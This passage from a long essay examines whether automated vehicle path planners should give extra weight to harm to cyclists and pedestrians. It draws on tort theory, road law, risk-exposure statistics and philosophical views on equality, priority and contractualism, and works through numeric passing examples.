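Choosing the path with the lowest predicted harm introduces a further bias, which Wang and colleagues point out in their own planner. Some predictions are too low by chance, and the planner will tend to pick those paths, so the expected reduction in injuries is too optimistic. They suggest choosing the path with one injury model and assessing the result with another, independent one.

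If a vehicle's software is too uncertain about where other road users will go, it can rate every path as dangerous and stop altogether. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. Geisslinger and colleagues accept that a vehicle must take some risk to drive at all, but their planner could still freeze if the designer set the maximum acceptable risk too low. Once every path exceeds that limit, the planner leaves lost time out of its calculation, so waiting carries no penalty until a path becomes safe enough. A large vulnerability weight has a similar effect near pedestrians, because it raises the penalty for every path that passes them.

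In the T-junction tests by Tolksdorf and colleagues, extra caution slowed the car without giving other road users more space. When the planner counted only other people's risk and modelled them as very uncertain about its movements, the car travelled an average of 46.4 m, compared with 52.3 m for the selfish version. Its average distance to the nearest road user was also smaller, at 3.6 m instead of 4.1 m.

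## The argument from who creates the danger

The Munich planner's discount for motorised road users and Krügel and Uhl's possible bonus for cyclists have a similar justification, which is that motor vehicles endanger other people more than bicycles do. As an argument for an extra weight, it runs as follows:

1. People who impose a risk on others owe them extra protection if those others impose no similar risk in return.
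2. Motor vehicles impose such a risk on people who walk and cycle.
3. A vehicle's decision rule should therefore count harm to people who walk and cycle more heavily than the same harm to people in motor vehicles.

The second premise is supported by the fact that the pedestrian undergoes nearly all of the change in velocity in a collision. A pedestrian can still endanger a driver, for instance by making the driver swerve into a tree, but the driver poses a far greater risk to the pedestrian.

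### Nonreciprocal risk

The first premise comes from tort law, which decides when someone who injures another person must compensate them. Fletcher (1972) argues in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* that victims should receive compensation for injuries from a nonreciprocal risk, meaning one greater than, and of a different order from, any risk the victim imposed on the injurer. A pilot imposes such a risk on people in the houses below, who do nothing to endanger the plane. Two pilots flying near each other impose the same risk on one another, so neither owes the other compensation after a collision unless one of them flew carelessly.

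In a nineteenth-century English case, water from a new reservoir flooded a neighbour's coal mine, and the reservoir's owner had to pay. Fletcher thinks the owner would not have had to pay in a textile district full of mills and reservoirs. The reservoir would have been just as dangerous there, but the neighbour would have created a matching danger of flooding. The principle behind both results is that everyone has a right to "roughly the same degree of security from risk".

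People driving normally impose reciprocal risks on each other, but motoring as a whole imposes a nonreciprocal risk on pedestrians. Fletcher is less certain about bicycles. He treats it as a matter of judgement whether driving a car and riding a bicycle create the same kind of risk.

Injury estimates make the comparison less dependent on judgement, but they also show that drivers' risks to each other are often unequal. In the earlier head-on crash between a pickup and an ordinary car, the car's driver was about eight times as likely to be seriously injured. If the argument is sound, a decision rule should also count harm to people in small cars more heavily than harm to people in large pickups. In *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, Berkey finds it morally troubling that manufacturers sell large SUVs mainly to wealthier buyers, who become safer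 by putting people in ordinary cars at greater risk.

### When people may put others at risk

A strict right against nonreciprocal risk would forbid driving near anyone on foot. According to *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, most philosophers would take this as a reason to reject the right, since they assume that driving is permissible. The first premise therefore needs an account of when people may put others at risk.

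Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, starts from a right not to have others put one at risk and looks for the conditions that override it. He tries five rules in turn. Under each, one person may expose another to a risk only if:

1. the benefits outweigh the risk, whoever receives them;
2. the benefits to the exposed person outweigh the risk;
3. the second rule is met, or several people share the same risk and the exposed person gains from the arrangement;
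4. the risk belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage;
5. that system is also equitable.

The first rule would let a factory harm its neighbours for the benefit of customers elsewhere. The second would stop almost all traffic, because Hansson gains nothing when strangers drive around Stockholm. The third permits driving among people who all drive, but it doesn't let people exchange different kinds of risk. The fourth allows such exchanges, so someone who lives beside one factory and buys the products of another can gain from the whole system. But the fourth rule would also permit a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is barely better off than it would be outside society. Hansson adds the fifth rule to exclude this.

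A person who never drives gets no benefit from the exchange of risks among drivers, but still gains from ambulances, buses and the lorries that supply shops. This benefit helps to justify allowing traffic at all, but receiving it doesn't amount to accepting the risk, because the person has no practical way to refuse it. Hansson rejects actual consent as a test for a related reason, since requiring it would let everyone veto everyone else's driving. Fletcher does appeal to a kind of waiver, but only by people who take part in a risky activity themselves, and buying groceries that came by lorry hardly counts as taking part in driving.

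The non-driver can therefore still ask for a fair share of the system's advantages, but lower speed limits, better pavements, cheap buses or generous compensation could all provide it. Hansson's fifth rule supports doing something for people who bear the risk without driving, and a weight in the planner is only one way to do that.

### Whether the risks even out

Most drivers also walk, and many cycle. If everyone spent the same amount of time in each role, the risks that people impose and bear might balance over a lifetime. Fletcher would not accept this reply, because he looks at what victims were doing when they were injured, so a driver out for a walk counts as a pedestrian. Hansson's rules apply to the whole system of risks, so the balance over a lifetime matters on his approach.

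The earlier example with five people in the other car shows how much depends on this. Over a million passes, position A, nearer the cyclist, would seriously injure about 300 cyclists and 100 car occupants. Position B would injure about 120 and 300. Suppose that all these injuries happen in a town of 100,000 people who cycle equally often. In one version of the town, everyone also rides in cars equally often. In the other, a fifth of the people never do, and the rest share all the car injuries. Each person's chance of a serious injury is then:

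| | Position A | Position B |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone cycles and rides in cars | 0.400% | 0.420% |
| Mixed town: people who only cycle | 0.300% | 0.120% |
| Mixed town: people who do both | 0.425% | 0.495% |

If everyone does both, a weight that moves the automated car to position B makes everyone slightly less safe, so nobody has a reason to want it. Berkey makes a similar point about motorists. People generally don't know in advance which side of a conflict they will be on, so minimising total harm tends to spread the risk fairly evenly.

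In the mixed town, position B cuts the risk to people who only cycle by more than half and raises everyone else's by about a sixth. The argument from who creates the danger supports B, since the people who only cycle create almost none of it. But they are already the safer group in position A, because they are never in a car crash, so someone who cared only about helping those at greatest risk would choose A.

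Real towns resemble the mixed one because they include children and people who can't afford a car or can't drive. The risks don't even out for these groups. But a planner can't detect which cyclists have a car at home, so a weight would also benefit cyclists who drive the rest of the week.

### Who imposes the risk of a robotaxi trip

An automated car's passenger doesn't steer, which makes it less obvious that the passenger imposes any risk. Kauppinen, in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, argues that a user can still be "liable" to harm. A liable person has lost the right not to suffer a particular harm, but need not deserve it or be to blame. When an accident has become inevitable, people are liable if they are responsible for creating the dangerous situation and it is possible to shift the harm to them. Responsibility has three conditions:

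- the person could have known that the action carried more than a negligible risk of such a situation;
- the person had an alternative without unreasonable cost;
- the action was voluntary.

In Kauppinen's main example, Jerry's well-maintained self-driving car goes out of control beside a park. It can either hit Janey, who is sunbathing, or fall into a ravine with Jerry inside. Jerry chose to travel in a fast, heavy machine, while Janey created negligible risk by lying in a park. A human driver might be permitted to save their own life. But the programmer is a third party with no special duty to him, so Kauppinen concludes that the software should by default direct more of the risk to Jerry.

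In earlier work, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin object that someone like Jerry did the same as every other user and was merely unlucky. Kauppinen replies that bad luck removes blame, but that making Janey suffer for Jerry's choice is still unfair. But because Jerry's care reduces his liability, Kauppinen suggests that the software could choose at random, perhaps with a four-in-five chance of risking Jerry's life and a one-in-five chance of risking Janey's.

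Unlike this lottery, a decision rule that gave Janey's risk any weight above 1 would send the car into the ravine every time if she and Jerry faced the same harm. The size of the weight matters only when the harms differ. With a weight of 1.25, the car would spare Jerry if his expected harm were more than 1.25 times Janey's.

The argument applies less strongly to a robotaxi passenger than to Jerry. The passenger brings a heavy car onto the street by ordering it, and knows that cars sometimes kill people. Kauppinen compares users with managers, who share responsibility for those who work for them. The comparison fits an owner who maintains and updates a car better than someone who books a ten-minute ride. The robotaxi company chooses the software, maintains the cars and earns the fares, so it seems to have much more responsibility than the passenger.

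But a company can't be physically injured, so the planner can shift physical risk only to the passenger, even if most of the responsibility lies with the company. The company can bear other burdens, including slower trips, damaged cars and compensation. An empty robotaxi should crash into a wall rather than a pedestrian, and the expected-harm rule already requires this without any weight.

Some passengers are not liable at all. Kauppinen excuses a driver who has the only means of getting a heart-attack patient to hospital in time. The same reasoning would excuse a passenger who can't walk far and has no bus to take. A planner has no good way to determine why someone is in the car, so discounting harm to all passengers would treat some of them unfairly.

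### The people in the other car

In the running example, an empty automated car passes between a cyclist and another car. Kauppinen's argument gives the cyclist little or no priority, because the people in the other car are liable only if they helped to create the danger, and a driver keeping to a lane arguably has not. His account also applies only once an accident is inevitable, whereas the example concerns how much room the automated car leaves in ordinary traffic.

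Berkey's broader principle, which covers ordinary driving, is that designers should distribute the risks of the road equally among everyone whom motor vehicles might harm, unless there is a morally compelling reason not to. Reducing total harm is one such reason, and Berkey gives it priority over equality. He then suggests that people who choose to ride in vehicles should bear more risk than pedestrians and cyclists, because they introduce the danger for their own benefit. This group would include people in other cars as well as the autonomous vehicle's own passengers.

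Berkey says he can't defend this last step in detail, and it fits badly with the rest of his principle. He thinks it may be wrong for a car to swerve into one pedestrian even if this is the only way to protect several occupants from very serious harm. Yet swerving could reduce total harm, and elsewhere he gives priority to reducing total harm. He would need to explain why that priority holds between motorists but not between motorists and pedestrians.

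His worked examples don't test the extra protection either. In one, an autonomous car meets a bus carrying 31 people on a cliffside road. If the car stays in its lane, the bus will almost certainly swerve and has a 90% chance of going over the cliff. If the car drives into the cliff wall, its only occupant has a 10% chance of dying. Staying in the lane leads to about 28 expected deaths and hitting the wall leads to 0.1, so under the expected-harm rule the car would hit the wall even without any extra weight.

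The example with five people in the other car is a better test, because moving to position B causes slightly more serious injuries than it prevents. A designer who chooses position B needs to explain why a passenger who accepted a lift has a weaker claim to protection than the cyclist. The danger of cars is not enough of an explanation, because the passenger neither drove the other car nor sent the automated car through the gap.

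### How threat differs from vulnerability

Even if the argument succeeds, it supports a weight based on how little threat a person creates. This often differs from a weight based on how easily the person is injured:

| | Weight by vulnerability | Weight by lack of threat |
|---|---|---|
| Motorcyclist | High | Fairly low |
| Bus passenger | Low | High |
| Child in a heavy car | Low | High |
| Cyclist near a pedestrian | High | High, but perhaps below the pedestrian's |

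A motorcyclist is much easier to injure than a driver but can be nearly as dangerous to someone on foot. By the earlier momentum formula, a motorcycle and rider weighing 280 kg would change a 75 kg pedestrian's velocity by about 32 km/h in a collision at 40 km/h, compared with 38 km/h for a car. A bicycle and rider weighing 90 kg and travelling at 20 km/h would change the pedestrian's velocity by only 11 km/h.

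A bus poses a considerable threat to pedestrians, but its passengers share responsibility for it. At the same speed, a bus changes a pedestrian's velocity only slightly more than a car does. If buses and cars hit pedestrians equally often per kilometre, each of 30 bus passengers accounts for roughly a thirtieth of the danger that a lone driver creates. The Munich planner's responsibility term rises with a vehicle's mass, so it would wrongly give the bus a larger discount than the car.

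A child passenger didn't choose the heavy car and should count as fully as a pedestrian. But the planner can't protect the child without also protecting the driver, so discounting harm to the driver may have little effect when a child is in the car.

Whether a cyclist and a nearby pedestrian should get equal weight depends on whose safety is considered. Neither poses much threat to an approaching automated car, so they get the same weight if each is compared only with the car. If threats to everyone count, the pedestrian should get slightly more weight, because the cyclist could injure the pedestrian. Fletcher's principle supports equal weights because it compares two parties at a time.

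A designer who accepts the argument should therefore not apply one multiplier to all vulnerable road users. It would be more consistent to discount the risk to people who choose to drive or ride a motorcycle, but not the risk to passengers.

### The Highway Code's hierarchy

Britain's official road rules use vulnerability and threat for different purposes. Since January 2022, *The Highway Code* has included a "hierarchy of road users" that places the people most at risk in a collision at the top. Safe Driving for Life's *The Highway Code and the New Hierarchy of Road Users* (2022) gives the order as pedestrians, then cyclists, horse riders and motorcyclists, then car and van drivers, and finally bus and lorry drivers.

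Rule H1 of *The Highway Code* gives the greatest responsibility to people whose vehicles can do the most harm. Motorcyclists are near the top of the Code's hierarchy of road users because they are easy to injure, but Rule H1 applies to them as strongly as to drivers. Cyclists also have a responsibility to reduce danger to pedestrians. The rule calls for care but doesn't specify how many injuries to drivers would be acceptable to prevent one injury to a cyclist, so a designer can't derive a weight from it.

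Bikeability's *The Highway Code* explains that the Code's "must" rules are law and its "should" rules are recommendations, although courts may use the Code as evidence when deciding who is liable.

There is little sign that the hierarchy has made roads safer. *The Highway Code in Review*, by the law firm Anthony Gold, cites a survey in which 25% of British adults were unaware of the changes. Of those who knew of them, only 28% could correctly answer a question about the safe distance for overtaking a cyclist. Provisional figures for 2022 showed 4% fewer deaths and 6% fewer serious injuries, but declines that small could easily have other causes, such as changes in traffic.

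Better publicity might help. In an evaluation with more than 250 drivers, a short film greatly improved knowledge of the new rules, according to GB News' *Drivers fail to follow updated Highway Code rules*, though this knowledge may not change how they drive. Cycling UK's *Government urged to rethink road safety four years after changes* (2026) was still calling for an awareness campaign. Software doesn't forget rules or need publicity to learn them, so these weak results among human drivers are no reason to expect the same from a planner.

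### Compensation after a crash and steering before it

French and Dutch law favour people outside motor vehicles when deciding who pays for a crash. Under France's Badinter law of 1985, injured people who were not driving a motor vehicle receive compensation for their injuries even if they were careless. The main exception is when their own inexcusable fault was the only cause of the crash. Drivers can lose some or all of their compensation if they were at fault.

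The French rule depends more on who creates the danger than on who is vulnerable to it. A motorcyclist counts as a driver and lacks the special protection, while a bus passenger and a child riding in a heavy car both have it.

Article 185 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act 1994 makes the owner or keeper of a motor vehicle liable for injuries to pedestrians and cyclists unless circumstances beyond the driver's control caused the crash. Dutch courts generally award children under 14 full compensation and older victims at least half, unless the victim acted with intent or extreme recklessness. The article doesn't cover people in another moving motor vehicle, so a bus passenger has to rely on other rules.

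These laws don't show that a vehicle should steer towards drivers to protect cyclists. After a crash, an insurer can pay an injured cyclist without injuring anybody else, and premiums spread the cost over many motorists. Before a crash, a planner can sometimes protect the cyclist by slowing down, which makes the trip longer. If it moves closer to another car instead, it puts the people in that car at risk of injury.

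Fletcher limits his own principle in a similar way. He calls compensation a "surrogate" for equal security and says that a right to compensation doesn't entitle people to stop a risky activity. He argues that society may sometimes need to distribute risk unequally, but that it should then compensate those who suffer from it. Fletcher (1986) again presents reciprocity as a test for imposing liability after an injury.

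A European Commission expert group also addressed the distribution of risk and the compensation of victims in different recommendations (Santoni de Sio, 2021, *The European Commission report on ethics of connected and automated vehicles*). The group wanted vehicles to behave differently around pedestrians and cyclists so that these people would be as safe as other road users, but not safer.

Compensation can weaken the case for an extra weight, because it repays some of what drivers owe the people they endanger, but it can't repay someone who dies. A company also shouldn't let its likely payouts determine the weights, because courts usually award more for lost earnings to people with high incomes. Software that minimised payouts would therefore protect a well-paid cyclist more than a poor one.

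In 2017, Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving stated that, in unavoidable accidents, parties involved in creating mobility risks must not sacrifice those who are not involved. In the same guideline, it said that programming a vehicle to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The clause about uninvolved parties therefore limits how a vehicle may reduce injuries, whereas a weight would let enough injuries on one side outweigh those on the other. On a natural reading, the guideline forbids a car to swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian to save its passengers, however many there are.

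The guideline doesn't define who is involved. A pedestrian on the pavement is clearly not involved, but a cyclist in traffic and a passenger in an oncoming car are harder to classify. If both count as involved, the clause doesn't help the automated car choose between them.

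## The arguments from inequality and from the worst off

Another argument for an extra weight is that people bear the danger unevenly, whoever creates it. In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, the report of a European Commission expert group, Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues (2020) argue that automated vehicles should reduce this inequality. Their Recommendation 5 starts with statistics for whole groups of road users, but its effect depends on what vehicles do in individual encounters.

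### Recommendation 5

Researchers would first calculate the ratio of harm to exposure for each category of road user. Manufacturers would then calibrate their vehicles to narrow the largest gaps in this ratio. Bonnefon and colleagues call these gaps inequalities in "vulnerability", but the ratio depends on how often people crash as well as how easily a crash injures them.

In their example, cyclists account for a larger share of deaths than of the hours people spend on the road, and car crashes cause many of those deaths. Regulators could then require manufacturers to show how their vehicles reduce the ratio between those two shares. The vehicles might slow down near cyclists or give them more space, even if other road users get less. This applies only if the vehicle can detect cyclists reliably and the total harm to any other category of road user does not rise above its current baseline.

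Bonnefon and colleagues say this "would not amount to giving greater value to the safety of cyclists", because it corrects an inequality that human drivers partly cause. Whether they are right depends on whether the baseline is human driving or the other positions the car could take. In the earlier example with five people in the other car, cars in position A would seriously injure 300 cyclists and 100 car occupants over a million passes, while cars in position B would seriously injure 120 cyclists and 300 occupants. Suppose that human drivers would have seriously injured 400 cyclists and 350 occupants. Both positions are then safer than human driving for both groups, and Recommendation 5 favours B because it prevents more injuries to cyclists. But B also causes more injuries in total than A, so a designer who chooses B gives a cyclist's injury at least 1.11 times the weight of an occupant's,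 even if the reason is to correct an inequality.

If human drivers would have injured only 100 occupants, the baseline condition rules out B. Any change that helps cyclists without adding to anyone else's injuries also lowers the total, so the expected-harm rule would already require it. Under Recommendation 5, a weight can therefore change the decision only where automated cars have already made other people safer than they are today. In those cases, regulators may give up part of that improvement to reduce injuries to cyclists.

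Bonnefon and colleagues' claim is more convincing as a description of the aim. The special treatment should end when the gap closes, but a fixed multiplier would keep favouring cyclists even if they became the safest people on the road.

### Hours, kilometres or trips

Recommendation 5 needs a measure of exposure, and the choice of measure can change which group is worst off. Haddak (2016), in *Exposure-based Road Traffic Fatality Rates by Mode of Travel in France*, combined police records of deaths in 2007 and 2008 with a national travel survey. The counts give these death rates:

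| | Per 100 million hours | Per billion km | Per 100 million trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 15 | 42 | 3.7 |
| Cyclists | 23 | 23 | 7.5 |
| Car occupants | 16 | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| Motorcycle and moped users | 359 | 115 | 100 |

Per kilometre, pedestrians were almost 12 times as likely to die as car occupants, and nearly twice as likely as cyclists. Per hour, they were about as safe as car occupants, and per trip they were safer. Most of the per-kilometre gap between pedestrians and car occupants comes from speed, since people on foot covered 3.6 km in an hour and people in cars covered 43. A French regulator using the per-kilometre rate would have told manufacturers to give pedestrians more protection, but one using the hourly rate would have found no gap between the two groups.

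Australian data show the same reversal. *Risk Matrix*, by Ibrahim, Logan and colleagues, reports rates of death and serious injury in Victoria. The pedestrians' rate was nearly six times the car drivers' rate per kilometre, but about a fifth lower per minute. The cyclists' rate was 13 times the drivers' rate per kilometre and 4.6 times per minute.

Which group is worse off also depends on the severity of the injuries counted. According to Brake's *UK road safety*, which uses official figures for Great Britain in 2025, pedestrians had a slightly higher death rate than cyclists (24 against 22 per billion miles), but cyclists had about three times the rate of serious injuries (1,173 against 385). Car occupants had 2 deaths and 41 serious injuries per billion miles, but these figures understate the gap between them and the other two groups. According to the Department for Transport's *Reported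 road casualties Great Britain, annual report* (2025), the rates for car occupants use miles driven by vehicles, so a car with four people in it adds only one mile for every mile it travels.

Haddak prefers hours to kilometres because people who travel in different ways spend similar amounts of time travelling each day but cover very different distances. Bonnefon and colleagues also use hours in their example. Neither measure is ideal for a trajectory planner, which can protect people only when its vehicle comes near them. Haddak suggests that pedestrians have a low death rate per trip because parked cars often separate them from traffic. Time spent on a sheltered pavement lowers the average but doesn't make it safer to cross the road in front of a car.

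Sorting people by how they travel also hides large differences within each group. French men aged 17 to 20 died in cars at a rate of 102 per 100 million hours, more than four times the rate for cyclists. Motorcyclists were by far the worst off on every measure, so a programme that followed the statistics would give them the most extra protection. Haddak attributes their risk to speed combined with a lack of protection, and asks whether public health policy should discourage motorcycling instead. A planner that leaves motorcyclists more room can do little about their speed.

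### Equality, priority and maximin

Santoni de Sio, the expert group's rapporteur, lists among the open questions the philosophical ground on which a higher risk for some road users is wrong. Three principles could supply one:

- *Equality*: it is bad in itself if some people face more risk than others.
- *Priority*: reducing a person's risk matters more the higher that risk is.
- *Maximin*: the highest risk that anyone faces should be as low as possible.

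*Equality or Priority?* (Parfit, 1995) explains the difference between equality and priority with an analogy. People high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and would find it just as hard if nobody lived further down. In the same way, a person's priority depends on how badly off they are, not on how they compare with others.

Philosophers usually apply these principles to how well people's lives go. To apply them to a vehicle's choice of path, a designer has to treat facing a risk as a way of being badly off. In the example with five people in the other car, the figures are:

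| | Position A | Position B |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist's risk | 0.00030 | 0.00012 |
| Each occupant's risk | 0.00002 | 0.00006 |
| Total risk | 0.00040 | 0.00042 |
| Gap between cyclist and occupant | 0.00028 | 0.00006 |
| Highest risk | 0.00030 | 0.00012 |
| Sum of squared risks | 9.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ |

Total risk is slightly lower in position A, but all three principles favour B. They differ in how much extra harm to the occupants they allow in order to protect the cyclist.

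### How large a weight each principle implies

Equality alone gives no definite weight, because a designer also has to decide how much it matters compared with total risk. One way is to add the gap to the total, multiplied by a number λ:

E(x) = R_cyclist + 5·R_occupant + λ·(R_cyclist − R_occupant)

Position B has the lower score whenever λ is greater than about 0.09, so even a slight concern for equality can change the choice. Collecting the terms gives the cyclist's risk a coefficient of 1 + λ and each occupant's risk a coefficient of 1 − λ/5. At λ = 1, the cyclist's risk counts 2.5 times as much as an occupant's.

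Priority can produce a weight without anyone setting one for cyclists. The simplest method is to square each person's risk before adding:

S(x) = Σᵢ Rᵢ(x)²

Squaring gives high risks disproportionately more weight than low ones. In position A, the cyclist contributes 9.0 × 10⁻⁸ and the five occupants together contribute 0.2 × 10⁻⁸. In position B, the cyclist contributes 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ and the occupants 1.8 × 10⁻⁸, so the total is about a third as large as in position A.

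The implied weight follows from the identity a² − b² = (a − b)(a + b). When the car moves from A to B, the rule multiplies each person's change in risk by the sum of that person's risks in the two positions. The sum is 0.00042 for the cyclist and 0.00008 for an occupant, so a change in the cyclist's risk counts 5.25 times as much as an equal change in an occupant's. Poszler and colleagues' factors give a cyclist only 1.6 times the weight of a car occupant.

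The designer still has to choose the exponent. Raising each risk to the power 1 gives the expected-harm rule, and very high powers approach maximin:

| Exponent | Implied weight on the cyclist | People in the other car needed to make A better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (expected harm) | 1 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 2.3 | 11 |
| 2 (squared risk) | 5.25 | 24 |
| 3 | 27 | 122 |
| Maximin | No limit | No number is enough |

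The idea of priority gives no reason to choose an exponent of 2 over 1.5 or 3. A designer who squares the risks is therefore still making a moral judgement, but through the choice of an exponent rather than a multiplier.

These weights also depend on a person's whole risk, not on vulnerability alone. If the other car were so flimsy that each occupant faced more risk than the cyclist, the squared-risk rule would favour the occupants, while a fixed vulnerability weight would still favour the cyclist. The rule also avoids counting vulnerability twice, because the exponent gives priority to whoever faces the most risk, whatever the cause.

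Maximin gives absolute priority to the person at highest risk, which no finite weight can represent. The car must reduce the cyclist's risk as long as that risk is the highest, no matter how much risk this adds for people who would still face less. The Munich planner's worst-case term resembles maximin, but it ignores probability and so does not measure anyone's risk.

Goodin (1985), in *Protecting the Vulnerable*, argues that people have special responsibilities towards those whose interests depend on their choices, and that the responsibility grows with how much those choices affect them. The car's choice changes the cyclist's risk by 0.00018 and each occupant's by 0.00004, so the designer's responsibility to the cyclist is 4.5 times as strong as to any one occupant. The expected-harm rule already includes this factor, because it counts the whole change in each person's risk. Goodin's principle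 therefore explains why the cyclist should have more influence than any single occupant without requiring a further multiplier.

### Equal worth and levelling down

If a cyclist's life is worth no more than a driver's, it seems the rule should give their injuries equal weight. A defender of the squared-risk rule can reply that it applies the same formula to everyone. If the cyclist and the driver changed places, the extra weight would go to whoever was now on the bicycle. A fixed multiplier for cyclists is harder to defend this way, because it favours them even when someone else is in more danger.

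Equality faces a different objection, which Parfit calls the levelling down objection. Suppose that a third position, C, gives the cyclist and every occupant a risk of 0.00012. Compared with B, C doubles the occupants' risk and does nothing for the cyclist. But C has no gap in risk, so it is the best of the three if only equality matters. In one of Parfit's examples, blinding everyone who can see would by that standard be an improvement in one respect, because it would remove an inequality.

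Most egalitarians reply that equality is only one value among several, and that C is worse than B overall. The formula for E(x) shows when this reply works. With five occupants, C scores better than B only if λ is greater than 5. Above 5, the coefficient on each occupant's risk is negative, and the planner could improve its score by endangering them. With one occupant, the limit falls to 1, so a designer who wants to include equality should keep λ small or forbid changes that help nobody.

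Priority avoids the problem because nobody's squared risk falls when the car moves from B to C. Maximin ranks B and C equally because the highest risk is 0.00012 in both, so it needs a tie-breaking rule.

Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2018), in *Equality versus Priority*, nevertheless prefer egalitarian views, arguing that these better respect both the separateness of different people and the unity of each person's life. Unity requires, roughly, that a choice affecting only one person should depend on what is best for that person, without extra weighting. The squared-risk rule seems to pass at least a simple version of this test, because when only one person is at risk, the path with the lowest risk also has the lowest squared risk.

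### Fairness before and after the outcome

The calculations so far judge each position ex ante, by the risks people face before anyone knows who will be hurt. The case for B is much weaker ex post, when the comparison is between the people who end up injured. Over a million passes, A leaves 400 people seriously injured and B leaves 420. A cyclist and a car occupant with the same injury are equally badly off, so priority for the worse off gives them the same weight, and A is slightly better. An ex post rule could still give extra weight to deaths and permanent disabilities, whoever suffers them.

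Philosophers have argued over the two perspectives mainly within contractualism, the theory developed by T. M. Scanlon that an action is right if one can justify it to everyone it affects. Contractualists compare people's complaints one at a time, without adding them together. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) examines the version that Frick defends in *Contractualism and social risk* (2015), in which a complaint about a possible harm is weaker when the harm is less likely.

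In Frick's main example, a virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. One vaccine would save them all but paralyse one leg of each child. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of complete health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 would probably die. Judged by outcomes (ex post), a child who dies has the strongest complaint, which favours the vaccine that paralyses. Frick chooses the riskier vaccine, because someone who cared only about any one of the children would choose it for that child.

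In the passing example, no position is best for everyone. On Frick's view, the car should then protect whoever has the strongest complaint. Taking A instead of B raises the cyclist's risk by 0.00018, while taking B instead of A raises each occupant's risk by only 0.00004, so the car should take B. Each additional occupant who gets hurt faced an extra risk of one in 25,000, and the designer can tell them that the alternative would have imposed a greater burden on someone else.

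But the answer depends on when the designer makes the comparison. In the earlier town where everyone cycles and rides in cars equally often, A is slightly safer for everyone, so Frick's argument about the vaccine supports A when the company writes the software. Once the car meets a particular cyclist, his view supports B. To follow his view at every encounter, the company would have to override a policy that everyone had reason to prefer.

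Rüger raises a similar objection with a case in which a villain will either kill one hostage or leave 25 others with minor permanent injuries. If everybody knows which hostage would die, Frick's view protects that person. If nobody knows, Frick's view permits the killing, because it gives each of the 26 hostages an expected well-being of 9.62 out of 10 instead of 9.52. Rüger finds it implausible that knowing the victim's identity should matter so much.

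Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes counting both the harm people suffer and the risks they live under. A cyclist who never crashes could then complain about years of dangerous overtaking. This gives some support to an extra weight, though probably a small one, since a serious injury is a much greater burden than a small risk of one.

### When small risks add up

Favoring the cyclist causes more injuries when the other vehicle is full. Suppose it is a bus carrying 50 people, each with the same risks as the car's occupants. Over a million passes, switching from A to B would prevent 180 serious injuries to cyclists but cause 2,000 to bus passengers. The expected-harm and squared-risk rules both select A. Maximin still requires B, and so does Frick's view unless another principle overrides it.

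*Should the Numbers Count?* (Taurek, 1977) defends disregarding numbers in this way. Taurek argues that nobody experiences the sum of several people's suffering, so the deaths of five strangers are not a greater loss to anyone than the death of one. If he could save either the one or the five, he would toss a coin to give all six an equal chance of survival. On this reasoning, the small risks to 50 passengers cannot together outweigh the larger risk to the cyclist.

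Rüger answers that small risks add up differently from small harms. A thousand small risks of death can easily lead to somebody's death, whereas a thousand headaches never amount to a death for anyone. The 2,000 injured passengers would each have injuries as bad as the cyclists'.

Frick concedes part of this. In another of his examples, a mining company can either rescue one trapped miner or spend the money on lowering the risk of a fatal accident for 100 others from 3% to 1%. He would rescue the trapped miner, although the safety work would save two lives on average. If there were 1,000 other miners, the safety work would save 20, and Frick accepts that in this case his theory goes too far and the total loss of life must also count. Rüger complains that a theory that allows such an exception is hard to test. Fried (2011), in *Can Contractualism Save Us from Aggregation?*, goes further and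 argues that society can regulate ordinary risky activities only by taking into account how many people are affected.

John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, describes the underlying conflict as between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. John concludes that any ethics of risk should include the considerations that ex ante contractualism identifies, even if the theory is incomplete on its own. A planner could include them by using a moderate exponent, which favors the cyclist over a few occupants but not over a full bus.

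In *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, Voorhoeve (2014) argues for a different compromise, in which one adds up only claims that are relevant to the strongest competing claim. Saving many people from being permanently bedridden can then outweigh saving one from death, but sparing people a very minor harm cannot, however many they are. To decide which claims are relevant, Voorhoeve (2017), in *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize*, asks whether one could sympathise with a person's wish to put their own claim first.

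A bus passenger seems to pass this test, because the passenger faces the same kind of injury as the cyclist and the cyclist's stake is only 4.5 times as large. If the passengers' claims are relevant, they count in full, and the car should take position A both for the bus and for the car with five people. Voorhoeve's principle therefore implies no extra weight when one person's injuries compete with another's. It might give the cyclist absolute protection against much weaker claims, such as a few seconds' delay for each passenger.

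### One encounter or a whole life

All these comparisons use the risk from a single pass, but people care about their chance of getting through life without a serious injury. The expected-harm rule gives the same answer over either period because risks add up, but the squared-risk rule gives different answers. A cyclist who faces a risk of 0.0003 in one pass adds ten times as much to the squared-risk score as a cyclist who faces 0.00003 in each of ten passes, although their total risks are equal. This difference has no obvious moral justification.

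Using lifetime risk removes it. If L is a person's risk from everything else and r is the risk from this pass, the rule should minimise the sum of (L + r)². Because L is usually far larger than r, the weight on a change in someone's risk is nearly proportional to L. If the cyclist and the five occupants each have a 1% background risk of serious injury, the weight on the cyclist falls from 5.25 to about 1.02. This is below the 1.11 needed to change the choice, so the car should take position A. The weight could even fall below 1. In the earlier mixed town, this would happen for people who only cycled, because they were already the safer group.

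A planner can't look up anyone's lifetime risk, but can estimate it roughly from Haddak's hourly rates. If people spend about the same amount of time travelling, those who only cycle are about 1.5 times as likely to die in traffic over their lifetime as those who only use cars, and those who only walk are about as likely as car users. With squared lifetime risk, the weights would be about 1.5 for the cyclist and 1 for the pedestrian. A weight of 1.5 is enough to move the car to position B when the other car carries five people, but not when it carries seven. Most cyclists also walk and ride in cars, so their weight should be closer to 1.

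## Which differences between people a rule may use

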